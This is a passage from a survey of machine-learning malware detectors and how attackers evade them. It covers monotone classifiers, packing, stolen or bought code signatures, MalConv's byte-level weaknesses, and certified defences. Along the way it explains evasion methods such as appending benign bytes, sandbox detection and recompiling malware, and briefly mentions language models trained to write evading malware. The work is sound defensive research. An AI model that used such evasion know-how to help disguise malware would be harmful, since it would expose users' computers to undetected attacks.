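The third conversion concerned packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program and restore it when it runs. The original detector had a separate feature for each packer. An attacker who switches packers turns one of these features off and another on, so Incer and colleagues merged them into a single feature that is 1 if the program uses any packer. Similarly, they merged static and dynamic imports because a program can easily load a function at run time instead of listing it in the file.

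Their analysis is least convincing for features from the sandbox. They argue that an attacker can't easily remove a file operation because the malware needs it. Ransomware, for example, has to read and write most of the files on a disk. But malware can check whether it is running in a monitored environment, as Gimenez and colleagues point out, and do nothing if it is. Its file, process and registry features would then mostly be 0, however much damage it did on a victim's computer. The attacker could thus easily lower these features, even though the detector's design relies on him only being able to raise them. Packing makes this worse, because it can hide imports from anyone who inspects the file without running it, leaving the sandbox as the only place to observe them.

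### Can criminals get trusted signatures?

Incer and colleagues assumed that malware writers couldn't get a trusted company's signature. Signatures in general, though, have become easy to buy. In May 2026, Microsoft shut down a group it calls Fox Tempest, which signed other criminals' malware for a fee. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Takes Down Malware-Signing Service Behind Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes how the group used Artifact Signing, Microsoft's service for software developers. Applicants have to prove their identity, and Microsoft thinks the group very likely used identities stolen from people in the United States and Canada. Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours.

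Customers uploaded a malicious file and received a signed one, often disguised as a program such as Microsoft Teams. The standard service cost $5,000 and the fastest $9,500, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Group Operating Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool*. Microsoft revoked more than 1,000 certificates. TechRadar's *Microsoft takes down 'Fox Tempest' cybercrime service* quotes Microsoft admitting that Windows at first treated one of the signed programs as legitimate, though it would otherwise have flagged or blocked the program.

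This would defeat a detector that gives credit for any valid signature, but it should not defeat the one that Incer and colleagues built, because a three-day-old certificate in a stranger's name has no record of 100 harmless programs. Their assumption fails only if malware carries the signature of a company on the list. An attack on DigiCert, which issues certificates, came closer to that. Antipov (2026) reports in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* that hackers got into its system through a screenshot attached to a support request and stole 75 signatures. If any of them bore the name of a listed company, a detector trained before the theft would have treated the malware as that company's product. The designer can remove a compromised company from the list, but only after learning of the theft.

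Attackers have also tried to fake reputation. A feature based on reports from users' computers is only as hard to change as those reports are to fake. The finished detector's most used feature was a warning from the antivirus company Symantec about programs that few computers had run. Incer and colleagues considered this warning hard to remove because the attacker would have to install his program on many machines. But Parikh, Stewart and Treit, who worked on Microsoft's antivirus software, described an attack in 2018 that used artificial traffic to build up a certificate's reputation quickly. The attackers had guessed which features mattered, and Microsoft added models that filtered the fake traffic out of its data.

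### Is packing suspicious?

Packer use was the detector's second most frequently used feature. The security guarantee requires only that attackers who already pack their malware won't stop. Incer and colleagues give a plausible reason why they won't, since unpacked malware is easier for other antivirus products to recognise. But the detector must also be accurate, which depends on how many honest developers use packers.

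Many developers pack harmless programs to protect their code from copying. In files that an antivirus company collected from its customers over about three years, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75% of the malware and, in the worst case, 50% of the harmless programs. They also cite a study of 3 million downloads from 2014, in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones used known packers. If the difference is that small, packing is hardly evidence that a file is malicious.

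The detector may have relied on packing because of how Incer and colleagues labelled their data. They counted a file as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it, and antivirus products tend to flag packed files. Aghakhani and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Lakshman Nataraj packed harmless Windows system programs and submitted them to VirusTotal. With three of his four packers, 96.7% of the files drew at least ten detections. The four-product threshold would have labelled all of those files as malware. A detector trained on such labels could learn to flag packed files as existing products do, and a test that used the same labels would score those detections as correct.

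Merging all packers into one feature was still a good decision. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a detector on harmless programs packed with one group of packers and malware packed with another. It learned to identify the packer instead of detecting malware. Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection*, likewise found that detectors can learn to treat particular packers as signs of harmless or malicious software. An attacker can fool such a detector by switching to a packer that honest developers use. With the merged feature, the attacker gains nothing by switching, but honest developers can't benefit from their choice of packer either.

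### Keeping a decision tree monotone

Forbidding negative weights is enough for a linear model, but Incer and colleagues used decision trees, which can take account of combinations of features. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a file and ends with a number. Their software, XGBoost, builds many such trees one after another, each chosen to reduce the errors of those before it:

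fₘ(x) = fₘ₋₁(x) + βₘ bₘ(x).

Here fₘ is the score after m trees, bₘ(x) is the latest tree's output, and βₘ is that tree's weight. The total is monotone if every tree is monotone and no weight is negative. Keeping each tree monotone is the difficult part.

Suppose a tree first asks whether the file is packed. For unpacked files it then asks whether they import a function A, and for packed files whether they write at least 32 other files. The numbers in this table are invented:

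| File | Unrestricted tree | Tree with a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked, doesn't import A | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unpacked, imports A | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Packed, writes fewer than 32 files | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Packed, writes 32 or more files | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The unrestricted tree isn't monotone, even though each of its questions seems to point in the right direction. Importing A and writing many files each raise the number, and packed files have higher numbers on average. But an unpacked file that imports A and writes few files gets +0.3, and the attacker can reduce this to −0.1 by packing it.

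XGBoost prevents this by setting a bound whenever it splits the files into two groups. In the example, 0.1 is the highest number allowed anywhere in the unpacked branch and the lowest allowed anywhere in the packed one. XGBoost applies this bound to all later splits in both branches, so a file can never lose points by moving from the unpacked branch to the packed one. The method is greedy and doesn't reconsider a bound once it is set, so it may miss a more accurate monotone tree.

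### How much detection the guarantee cost

Incer and colleagues tested their detector on 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates in that period, they trained on 500,000 earlier scans and tested on the next 40,000. They compared the monotone detector with ordinary boosted trees that used all 200,000 features.

On average, the monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, and the ordinary one caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Security therefore lowered the detection rate by about 13 percentage points, though the drop ranged from 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014. The drop combines two losses, one from discarding half of the features and one from forbidding evidence of innocence. No ordinary detector was tested on the reduced features, so the results don't show which loss was larger.

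Both detectors got worse as they aged. Of the versions trained in March 2013, the monotonic one caught 57% of the malware that appeared immediately afterwards and the ordinary one caught 68%. By June 2014 they caught 44% and 47%, with false positive rates of about 4%. The ordinary detector had lost most of its advantage, which suggests that part of it came from details that soon went out of date. An operator who seldom retrains would therefore lose less detection by choosing the monotonic detector, though either one would perform poorly.

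Nobody attacked the detectors in these experiments, so the claim that the monotone detector resists evasion rests on the mathematics and the analysis of features. As evidence that ordinary detectors are vulnerable, Incer and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who knew the model needed to change only five features on average.

### Flagging a file when either detector does

An operator can also run both detectors and flag a file if at least one of them flags it. Incer and colleagues write this as

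f(x) = f_o(x) ∨ f_m(x),

where f_o is the ordinary detector's verdict, f_m is the monotone detector's, and ∨ means "or". An attacker who adds innocent features may get past the ordinary detector, but the monotone one will still flag whatever it flagged before.

The combination also adds up false alarms, so both detectors need higher thresholds than they would have alone. The operator can decide how to divide the false alarms between them. These are three of the settings that Incer and colleagues tried on data from November 2013:

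| Monotone detector alone | Ordinary detector alone | Either one | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.2% | 71.9% | 72.2% | 0.98% |
| 55.9% | 69.4% | 72.9% | 1.10% |
| 61.2% | 58.8% | 69.8% | 1.05% |

The middle setting catches about 73% of malware when nobody attacks, almost as much as the 74% that the ordinary detector alone caught at a similar false positive rate. The first column shows how much malware is still caught if the attacker defeats the ordinary detector completely. In the middle setting that is 56% of all malware, none of which the assumed attacker can get through, while malware in the other 17 percentage points could evade detection.

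The choice of setting affects detection under attack more than detection without one. From the first row to the last, the share that survives an attack rises by 24 points, while detection without an attack falls by less than 3. Results on the other dates were similar. With the monotone detector set to a false positive rate of about 0.5%, the combination caught an average of 75% of malware over the five dates, with a total false positive rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56%.

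Combining the detectors largely avoids the 13-point drop in detection when nobody attacks. Under attack, though, a monotone detector that can use the whole false positive budget catches about 62% of malware, and sharing the budget reduces this to 56%. A company that expects most attackers to add innocent features would do better with the monotone detector alone, while one that faces a mixture of careful and careless attackers would probably prefer the combination.

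### Microsoft's monotone models

Inspired by this research, Microsoft added its first monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. By about the middle of 2019 it had three, covering different kinds of attack, and ran them alongside its ordinary models. The first were logistic regression models without negative weights. They were simpler than the trees that Incer and colleagues used, and they ignored all signatures instead of keeping the trusted ones. Microsoft gives the example of LockerGoga, ransomware that criminals used against industrial companies in early 2019. It carried a valid signature, which an ordinary model might treat as evidence that the file is safe, but a model that ignores signatures can't.

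Microsoft reported that one of the three was the only model to block malware on about 200,000 devices in an average month. This suggests that the monotone models caught malware that the others missed. But Microsoft gave neither the total number of devices nor the number of harmless files that the model blocked, so it is unclear how often this happened or how much the models harmed honest developers. Microsoft also said that the monotone models caught less malware overall than the ordinary ones.

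Microsoft also presented the monotone models as a defence against the attack on Cylance. Whether the complete product has this protection depends on how it combines its models. Microsoft trained further models on the outputs of the first ones, a method called stacking, instead of using the simple "or" rule. Parikh and colleagues give an example from 2018, before the monotone models, in which a final model rated a file 0.91 for malware although three of the underlying models had rated it between 0.06 and 0.08.

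Stacking can combine conflicting verdicts well, but it can also lose the monotone models' guarantee. If the final model treats a low score from an ordinary model as evidence of innocence, an attacker who fools the ordinary model can also lower the final score. Microsoft does not explain its exact rule, but the figure of 200,000 devices suggests that a monotone model could trigger a block by itself, which would preserve the guarantee.

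Defender's models also ran on Microsoft's servers, which made it harder for attackers to test their files. Malware writers used to buy antivirus products and adjust their programs offline until nothing flagged them. Now they have to submit each attempt to Microsoft. Ordinary models benefit most from this, because monotone models already resist additions to a file.

The 2019 figures may not describe Defender today. In a later post, Microsoft presented a different approach that combines deep learning with fuzzy hashing, a technique that gives similar files similar fingerprints. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, researchers at the security company Outflank spent about three months training a language model to write malware, and in a 2025 test about 8% of its attempts got completely past Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's product for businesses. The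 monotone guarantee covers only additions to a file that a model already flags, so it does not cover a new program that the model never flagged.

### Why monotone features are enough

Gimenez and colleagues put the argument for monotone detectors into a general form that isn't limited to additions. They begin with the transformations M that an attacker can carry out, and write

P ≤_M P'

if he can turn program P into program P' by using any number of them. This orders programs by what the attacker can reach, however much the file changes. Many pairs have no order, since nobody can turn ransomware into a calculator while preserving its behaviour. Some pairs are ordered both ways because the attacker can undo the change.

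A detector is robust against M if the attacker can never turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. With features φ, score f and threshold τ as before, this means that whenever P ≤_M P',

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P')) ≥ τ.

Their result about monotone classifiers follows directly. If no transformation in M lowers any feature, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P'). A monotone f then gives f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P')), so a flagged program stays flagged.

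Whether a feature is monotone depends on who the attacker is. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand for an attacker without the malware's source code, as criminals who rent malware may be. The features include the number of sections, the number of imported functions, and signs that someone has removed a signature. This attacker can add sections to a file with a ready-made tool but can't easily remove an imported function. The malware's developer could rewrite the code to import fewer functions, so the same features would not be monotone against the developer.

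### What the converse does and doesn't provide

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable reprocessing of its features. Herzog and colleagues cite this as proof that monotonicity is necessary as well as sufficient for resisting additions. However, the result does not show that anyone who wants a robust detector must look for monotone features.

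A simplified version of the argument shows why. Suppose we have a robust detector of any design. Let v(P) be a feature that is 1 if the detector flags program P and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker can't change v from 1 to 0, because the detector is robust. Flagging every program with v = 1 is a monotone rule, and it gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

The new feature is the old detector's verdict, so this construction can't help anyone who doesn't already have a robust detector. The published proof is more general but works in a similar way, ordering the original feature lists by the detector's scores. The proof also assumes that the attacker can never lower the score, but the definition of robustness allows the score to fall as long as it stays above the threshold. Using the verdict as the feature avoids this problem.

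The converse shows that requiring monotonicity doesn't rule out any robust detector in principle. If making a detector monotone reduces its accuracy, better features might recover some of the loss, but the designer has to find them.

### ERDALT: learning the features from attacks

Gimenez and colleagues tried to find such features automatically, with a method called ERDALT. In their example, an attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent one, CreateFileEx. If a detector counts each function separately, every replacement lowers the CreateFile count by 1 and raises the CreateFileEx count by 1. The CreateFile count isn't monotone, so a careful designer would have to discard it. But the sum of the two counts stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use it.

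ERDALT looks for combinations of this kind. It first records how known attacks change a program's features. For each transformation T, the change is

δ = φ(T(P)) − φ(P),

which in the example is −1 for CreateFile, +1 for CreateFileEx and 0 for everything else. A first layer L then forms weighted sums of the original features, and training penalises L whenever one of these sums falls under a known attack. A monotone neural network takes the sums as its input. Both parts learn together, so L also has a reason to keep the sums that help to identify malware.

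If training succeeds completely, L(δ) ≥ 0 for every known change. Because L is linear, the effect of a whole series of attacks is the sum of their separate effects:

L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The inputs to the monotone network therefore never fall, whatever the order or number of the attacks. This proof requires the set of possible changes to be finite and known during training. Replacing one function call meets this requirement because it has the same effect in every program. Adding text does not meet it if the features include each character's share of the file, since a thousand added letters could halve that share in a small file and barely change it in a large one. Gimenez and colleagues therefore call ERDALT empirically robust and don't claim a certificate for it.

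They trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless programs, and tested them on 55,000 malicious programs from other families and 4,611 harmless ones. To measure robustness, they ran eight automated attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that the detector had flagged, and counted the programs that no attack got past the detector. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. Some detectors used the 40 hand-chosen features, and the others used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features.

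| Detector | Features | AUC | Programs that resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest | EMBER, fragile features removed | 95.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |
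| ERDALT with adversarial training | EMBER | 85.5% | 100% |

Monotonicity didn't help without suitable features. On EMBER, the monotone trees resisted slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones and were also less accurate. The attacks could lower some of the features, so the guarantee didn't apply. Choosing the features carefully helped much more. With the 40 features, even ordinary trees resisted the attacks on 99% of programs, though this was tested with only eight attacks, each limited to a minute. The monotone trees resisted them on 100%, and this is proven to hold for any attack that can't lower any of the 40 features. However, requiring monotonicity reduced the AUC from 92.3% to 76.2%.

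ERDALT did better than an ordinary neural network that used the same features. The ordinary network had an AUC of 91.6% and resisted the attacks on 82.0% of programs. When Gimenez and colleagues removed ERDALT's monotone constraint and kept only its first layer, it resisted the attacks on 91.0% of programs, so most of the improvement came from reprocessing the features.

A simpler method removes every feature that a known attack has ever lowered and trains an ordinary model on the rest. With a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, this method had a higher AUC than ERDALT and resisted all eight attacks completely. Adversarial training of a random forest also did well, with an AUC of 97.6% and resistance of about 95%. ERDALT can keep information that simple removal discards, as the CreateFile example shows, but that didn't make it a better detector than the simpler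 method in this experiment.

All of these defences learned from the same 1,033 attack examples, which seem to have come from the same software package as the test attacks. The results therefore show how well the defences handle familiar kinds of attack. If attackers find a new way to replace one function with another, ERDALT may rely on a sum that the replacement lowers, and would keep doing so until someone collected examples and retrained it. A hand-picked feature set has a similar weakness, because its designer may not have thought of the new method either. But the designer has at least listed the changes they consider impossible, so others can check that list before an attacker does.

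## Neural networks that read raw program bytes

The malware detectors discussed so far all use features that people defined. A neural network can instead take a program's raw bytes as input and learn which patterns matter. This saves expert work, and the designer doesn't have to parse malicious files, which often break the rules of their own format. But without a list of features, the designer can't check which feature values an attacker could lower.

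MalConv is the best-known neural network that reads raw program bytes. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, and it has been the standard network to test attacks and defences on ever since. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) uses transformers, a newer kind of network, but still starts its history of the field with MalConv.

### How MalConv turns bytes into a verdict

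A byte is a number from 0 to 255. MalConv processes roughly the first two million bytes of a file in four steps.

1. It replaces each byte with eight numbers from a table that it learns during training (the embedding). The byte values themselves would be misleading, because in program code 65 is no more similar to 66 than to 200.
2. It cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each. A filter is a set of weights that gives a high result when a window contains a certain pattern. A second set of weights, the gate, gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the two results.
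3. For each filter it keeps only the highest result from any window. This is called max pooling, and it reduces about 4,000 windows to 128 numbers.
4. The last layers weigh these 128 numbers and produce a probability that the file is malicious.

Raff and colleagues chose max pooling because the parts of a program can come in almost any order and the code that reveals malware may occur only once. Averaging over 4,000 windows would obscure it. After training on two million programs, the network was 94.0% accurate on one test collection and 90.9% on another, weighting malicious and harmless files equally.

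Max pooling also helps explain how unused bytes can change the verdict, in a version of the good word attack that uses byte patterns in place of words. Suppose one filter responds to a pattern that is common in office software, and the last layers treat a high result from it as evidence of innocence. The attacker adds a section that the program never uses, so its behavior stays the same, and fills that section with bytes that trigger the filter. The filter's highest result rises, so the score for "malicious" falls. The harmful code still triggers the same filters as before, but the new evidence outweighs it.

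### Non-negative weights for bytes

Fleshman and colleagues, whose non-negative spam filters could not be evaded by adding good words, built their defence mainly for MalConv. They trained it on two million files, with and without the non-negativity constraint, then attacked 1,000 malicious files. The attacker knew the network completely and could append a section of any size to a file. To fill that section, the attacker calculated which embedding values would lower the score most and chose the bytes with the closest embeddings.

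The attack got 95.4% of the files past the ordinary network but only 0.6% past the non-negative network. The ordinary network still caught the other 4.6% because their scores were so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1, so the attacker's calculation could not show which changes would lower the score. Fleshman and colleagues note that a persistent attacker could get around this.

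They also tested a simpler detector, a linear model that checks which of about 67,000 six-byte sequences (n-grams) a file contains. Appending the 41 most benign sequences, about 250 bytes in all, let every malicious file evade detection. When the model was restricted to non-negative weights, no malicious file evaded it this way.

The constraint made both detectors less accurate when nobody attacked:

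| Detector | Accuracy | Malware caught | Share of flagged files that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1% | 97.2% | 91.3% |
| MalConv, non-negative | 89.4% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| N-grams | 95.5% | 98.7% | 92.6% |
| N-grams, non-negative | 91.1% | 88.5% | 91.5% |

MalConv missed 11.2% of malware with the non-negativity constraint and 2.8% without it. The false positive rate hardly changed, and was about 9% for both versions if half of the test files were malicious, which fits the figures. As Fleshman and colleagues say, the constraint increased missed malware, whereas in their spam filters it increased both kinds of error. But a false positive rate of 9% is too high for a commercial antivirus product. Incer and colleagues measured their monotone detector at a false positive rate of about 1%, and these accuracy figures don't show how much malware non-negative MalConv would catch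 at that rate.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest running the ordinary network by default and switching to the non-negative one when an attack seems to be under way. The protection would then depend on noticing the attack, which the "or" rule from the previous section does not require.

### Why six files still got through

In theory, the non-negative network should have stopped every file. The six failures came from how MalConv handles short files. MalConv needs a fixed-length input, so it fills the remaining space with a special padding value that stands for "end of file". Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average than harmless ones and had more padding, so the network learned to associate padding slightly with malware.

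An appended section replaces some of this padding. For a few small files that were barely over the threshold, losing that padding was enough to change the verdict. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones, which shows that the attack's calculations did not cause the change. The loss of padding doesn't fully explain the result, because max pooling keeps only the strongest window. Small files have plenty of windows of pure padding, and any one of them should have preserved the signal. The decisive window may have been the one containing both the file's last bytes and the start of the padding.

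Fleshman and colleagues propose fixing all eight of the padding's numbers at zero. If the rest of the table and the filters also contain no negative numbers, appending bytes at the very end doesn't help an attacker, because every real byte counts for at least as much as the padding it replaces.

Inserting bytes before the end of a program can also affect detection, because it shifts everything after them. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) points out that MalConv reads a file in non-overlapping windows and cuts off whatever exceeds its length limit. After an insertion, code that used to fill one window may be split across two, and a filter that responded to it may no longer do so. The insertion may also push code near the end past the limit, so the network never reads it.

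Non-negative weights protect a detector against additions to a file only if those additions never lower any of the network's inputs. This is true when the input is a list of words but not when it is a sequence of bytes.

### How later attacks beat the constraint

*MAL2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2022) cites three studies that evaded non-negative MalConv, and traces the weakness to the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each byte value. Even if every number in the table is positive, changing a byte replaces one row with another, and the new row may contain lower numbers, however the byte values are ordered.

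The three attacks departed from the threat model to different degrees. Ceschin and colleagues (2019) entered a public contest in which the security company Endgame challenged researchers to get 50 working malicious programs past three detectors, one of them non-negative MalConv. They got all 50 past all three detectors by moving the original program into the part of the file that normally holds icons and similar resources, and adding new data. This violated Fleshman and colleagues' assumption that the harmful bytes stay where they are.

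Lucas and colleagues (2021) also altered existing content, changing the program's own instructions anywhere in the file while preserving its behaviour. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2021) came closest to the original threat model, because their attack added content generated by a language model trained on bytes. The constraint was meant to stop additive attacks like this one, so the attack's success is evidence of a weakness in the network as well as in the threat model.

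Kargarnovin and colleagues added an attacker who has the malware's source code, as its developer would. He inserts blocks of code that never run, full of function calls and text from ordinary Windows programs, and compiles the result. From his point of view this is still an additive attack, but compiling changes bytes throughout the file. They made 2,000 variants of one program and measured how many each detector caught:

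| Version of the detector | MalConv | Mal2GCN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.15% | 40.05% |
| Trained on similar attacks | 35.65% | 75.20% |
| Non-negative weights | 0.08% | 100% |

MalConv did worse with the non-negativity constraint than without it. Kargarnovin and colleagues suspect that compiling destroyed the byte sequences that the network associated with malware, which are the only evidence a non-negative network can use.

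### Giving the network a call graph

The detector Mal2GCN keeps non-negative weights but takes a graph of the program's function calls as input instead of raw bytes. A disassembler, a tool that recovers a program's instructions from its bytes, first finds the functions in a file and records which function calls which. For each function, Mal2GCN counts its uses of 500 selected Windows functions and 500 selected pieces of text. A graph network then combines each function's counts with those of its neighbours in the call graph. The results are averaged over all functions and passed to a small classifier.

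Adding a harmless call inside a function raises a count and lowers none, so Mal2GCN meets the condition that MalConv fails. Non-negative weights also reduced Mal2GCN's accuracy less, from 97.4% to 96.4%, compared with a drop from 95.0% to 90.5% for MalConv on the same data. This suggests that much of MalConv's loss comes from its use of raw bytes.

The perfect score in the table needs some caution, because all 2,000 variants came from Lime Crypter, a tool that criminals use to disguise malware. They are versions of one program, not independent tests. The proof also covers less than it seems to, because Kargarnovin and colleagues treat averaging as monotone, which is true only while the number of functions stays the same. If two functions have values of 6 and 2, the average is 4, and adding a function with a value of 0 lowers it to 2.7. Their attack put code inside existing functions, so it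 didn't test this. Averages have the same defect as the byte shares that Gimenez and colleagues warned about. Kargarnovin and colleagues also tried a sum and a maximum, neither of which would fall when such a function is added.

A static detector, which inspects a file without running it, is vulnerable to packing, encrypted text and programs that look up Windows functions only while running. These methods remove evidence from the call graph, so non-negative weights offer no protection against them.

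### Retraining on attacked programs

Adversarial training needs good examples of attacks, but it doesn't need a feature that moves in only one direction. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) gives results for a model from a commercial antivirus product, which reads sandbox reports instead of raw bytes. These reports list the files, registry keys, commands and Windows functions that a program used when it ran.

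They trained an attacking program by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, here for getting a malicious report classified as harmless. It could add entries of any kind and replace most of them, for example by giving a file a different name. It could not delete entries or replace calls to Windows functions, because that might break the malware. After each round of attacks they retrained the detector on the altered reports, and they did this 15 times. Then they trained a new attacker from scratch and tested it on reports that they had held back:

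| Training | Attacks that succeeded, up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| On attacks calculated from the model alone | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| On feasible attacks | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

The average report has about 1,000 entries, so the attacker could have changed nearly all of them. A detector gains little from training on changes that no real program could produce, as the middle row shows. Training on feasible changes worked much better and did not reduce accuracy.

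The comparison with MalConv is not fair, though. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used malware from only three families, chosen because they act maliciously even without an internet connection. They also edited the reports instead of the programs, because running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. They checked by hand on a few programs that such edits were possible. Their threat model excludes removing entries from a report, although malware could do this by detecting the sandbox and staying inactive, and a developer could do it by rewriting the source code.

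They also prove that a detector resists attack with probability p if the best possible attacker succeeds with probability 1 − p. This is close to a definition, and it gives a guarantee only if training has found the best attacker. A 0% success rate shows that one capable attacker failed, but a better one might succeed.

Adversarial training has a less impressive record on raw bytes. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *DRSM* that Lucas and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one version of the byte-adding attack, and that the share of malware these networks caught fell to between 84.4% and 90.1%. The non-negative MalConv of Fleshman and colleagues caught 88.8%, so the loss in detection looks similar, although the data were different. Saha and colleagues add that such training does not guarantee protection against other kinds of attack. MalConv caught only 36% of Kargarnovin and colleagues'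 variants even though it had been trained on that kind of attack.

### Certificates from deleted bytes

A certificate proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict on a given file. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtains one by deleting bytes at random. Its detector makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability p, and classifies the copies with a version of MalConv trained on files with bytes deleted in the same way. It bases its verdict on the share μ of copies classified as malicious.

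Suppose the attacker inserts r bytes. With probability pʳ the deletion removes all of them, and what is left could equally have come from the original file. The share of malicious verdicts therefore can't fall below μpʳ. For an attacker who may also delete and replace bytes, Huang and colleagues prove a slightly lower limit, μ − 1 + pʳ. If the detector flags files when at least half of the copies look malicious, the verdict is certain to survive r edits as long as

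μ − 1 + pʳ ≥ ½.

Since nobody can run all possible deletions, the detector estimates μ from a sample, and the certificate holds with high probability and not with certainty. These are some of the results on two collections of programs:

| Collection | Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Edits certified for the median file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none | 98.9% | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
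| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | none | 98.9% | – |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

A network can recognise malware from one byte in 200, but the certified 137 bytes are only about 0.06% of a typical file. A better network could hardly increase that number, because at a deletion rate of p = 0.995, even a file whose copies all look malicious is certified against only 138 edits. To certify a megabyte of added content, the detector would have to delete all but one or two bytes of a two-megabyte file.

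Huang and colleagues defend the small limit by pointing to YARA, a tool that searches files for known byte patterns. In their sample, 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so small edits can defeat many rules in use today. That is a good reason to want a certificate for small edits. But someone attacking a neural network can append any number of bytes, so the YARA result doesn't show that their edits will be small. Because evasion only involves making malware look benign, the researchers also required fewer malicious verdicts to flag a file. This raised the median certificate for malware to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy.

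In tests with six published attacks and no limit on edits, the detector resisted four better than ordinary MalConv did. Most of those attacks made far more edits than the certified number, so these results are useful evidence but not part of the proof.

### Certificates from divided files

Saha and colleagues certify much larger changes by assuming a more restricted attacker, who may alter only one continuous stretch of the file. Their detector, DRSM, divides the input into windows of w bytes, has MalConv classify each separately and takes a majority vote. A stretch of s bytes touches at most

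Δ = ⌈s/w⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each of these can switch sides, which changes the difference between the two camps by two votes. A flagged file is therefore safe if its malicious votes outnumber its harmless votes by more than 2Δ.

If a two-million-byte input is split into 20 equal windows, and 16 vote "malicious" and 4 vote "harmless", the verdict stays the same even if an attacker alters five windows, because the vote would still be at least 11 to 9. Any 400,000 consecutive bytes overlap at most five windows, so the attacker could rewrite them all without changing the verdict. This certificate is exact because it involves no sampling.

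DRSM was 98.2% accurate, compared with 98.6% for MalConv and 88.4% for the non-negative version of MalConv. The certificates covered at most 54% of the test files, and fewer when the attacker could change more bytes. Huang and colleagues object that few studies assume an attacker confined to one stretch of the file, and that many published attacks change bytes outside a single stretch. DRSM resisted nine attacks better than MalConv, including some that change bytes all over the file, but its certificate doesn't cover those.

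*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applies the same voting to inserted and appended content. Here the number of chunks grows with the file, so an attacker who can add unlimited content can outvote ten malicious-looking chunks with eleven harmless ones. Raff and colleagues had raised a related problem in 2017, when they tried classifying chunks separately. Criminals often hide malware inside a large harmless program, so most of the file looks harmless. The rule that Jorgensen and colleagues used for spam, which flags a message if any one part is bad, would resist added chunks, but a single misclassified chunk would be enough to block a legitimate program.

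*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) instead adds the randomness after feature extraction, to 2,381 features of each file. Its certificates cover only bounded changes to these features, so applying them to real files requires working out how much a given edit changes each feature. Appending one section can change many features at once.

### Thirty detectors on the same data

These studies used different files, thresholds and attacks, so their percentages are hard to compare. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 Windows detectors trained on the same data. It tests them on programs from five years later and attacks them with changes ranging from a few bytes to whole megabytes. Detectors with hand-designed features did best on almost every measure. Deep networks were about as accurate at first, but most of them did badly on the later programs or failed against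 small changes.

Ponte and colleagues set most detectors to a 1% false positive rate but left the certified ones at a simple majority vote, because changing the threshold might invalidate the proof. Huang and colleagues' method allows other thresholds because its formula includes them. With voting schemes that lack this option, the operator has to accept whatever false positive rate the vote produces, a serious drawback in a product that must almost never block legitimate software. Speed also matters, because many of these detectors would have to run on ordinary laptops, and random deletion needs on the order of a thousand classifications to certify a single file.

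## Android apps: transplanting code from harmless programs

Hand-designed features did best in Ponte and colleagues' comparison of Windows detectors, and most research on Android malware uses them too. The usual source is Drebin, which describes an app with nine kinds of string, including permissions, system functions, web addresses and the names of the app's screens. An app that asks to send text messages, for example, gets the string api_permissions::android_permission_SEND_SMS. Drebin ignores the order of the strings and how the parts of the app work together, so the detector receives only a set of strings. Among the Google Play apps that Herzog and colleagues used, the median app had 199 strings and the largest had 36,265.

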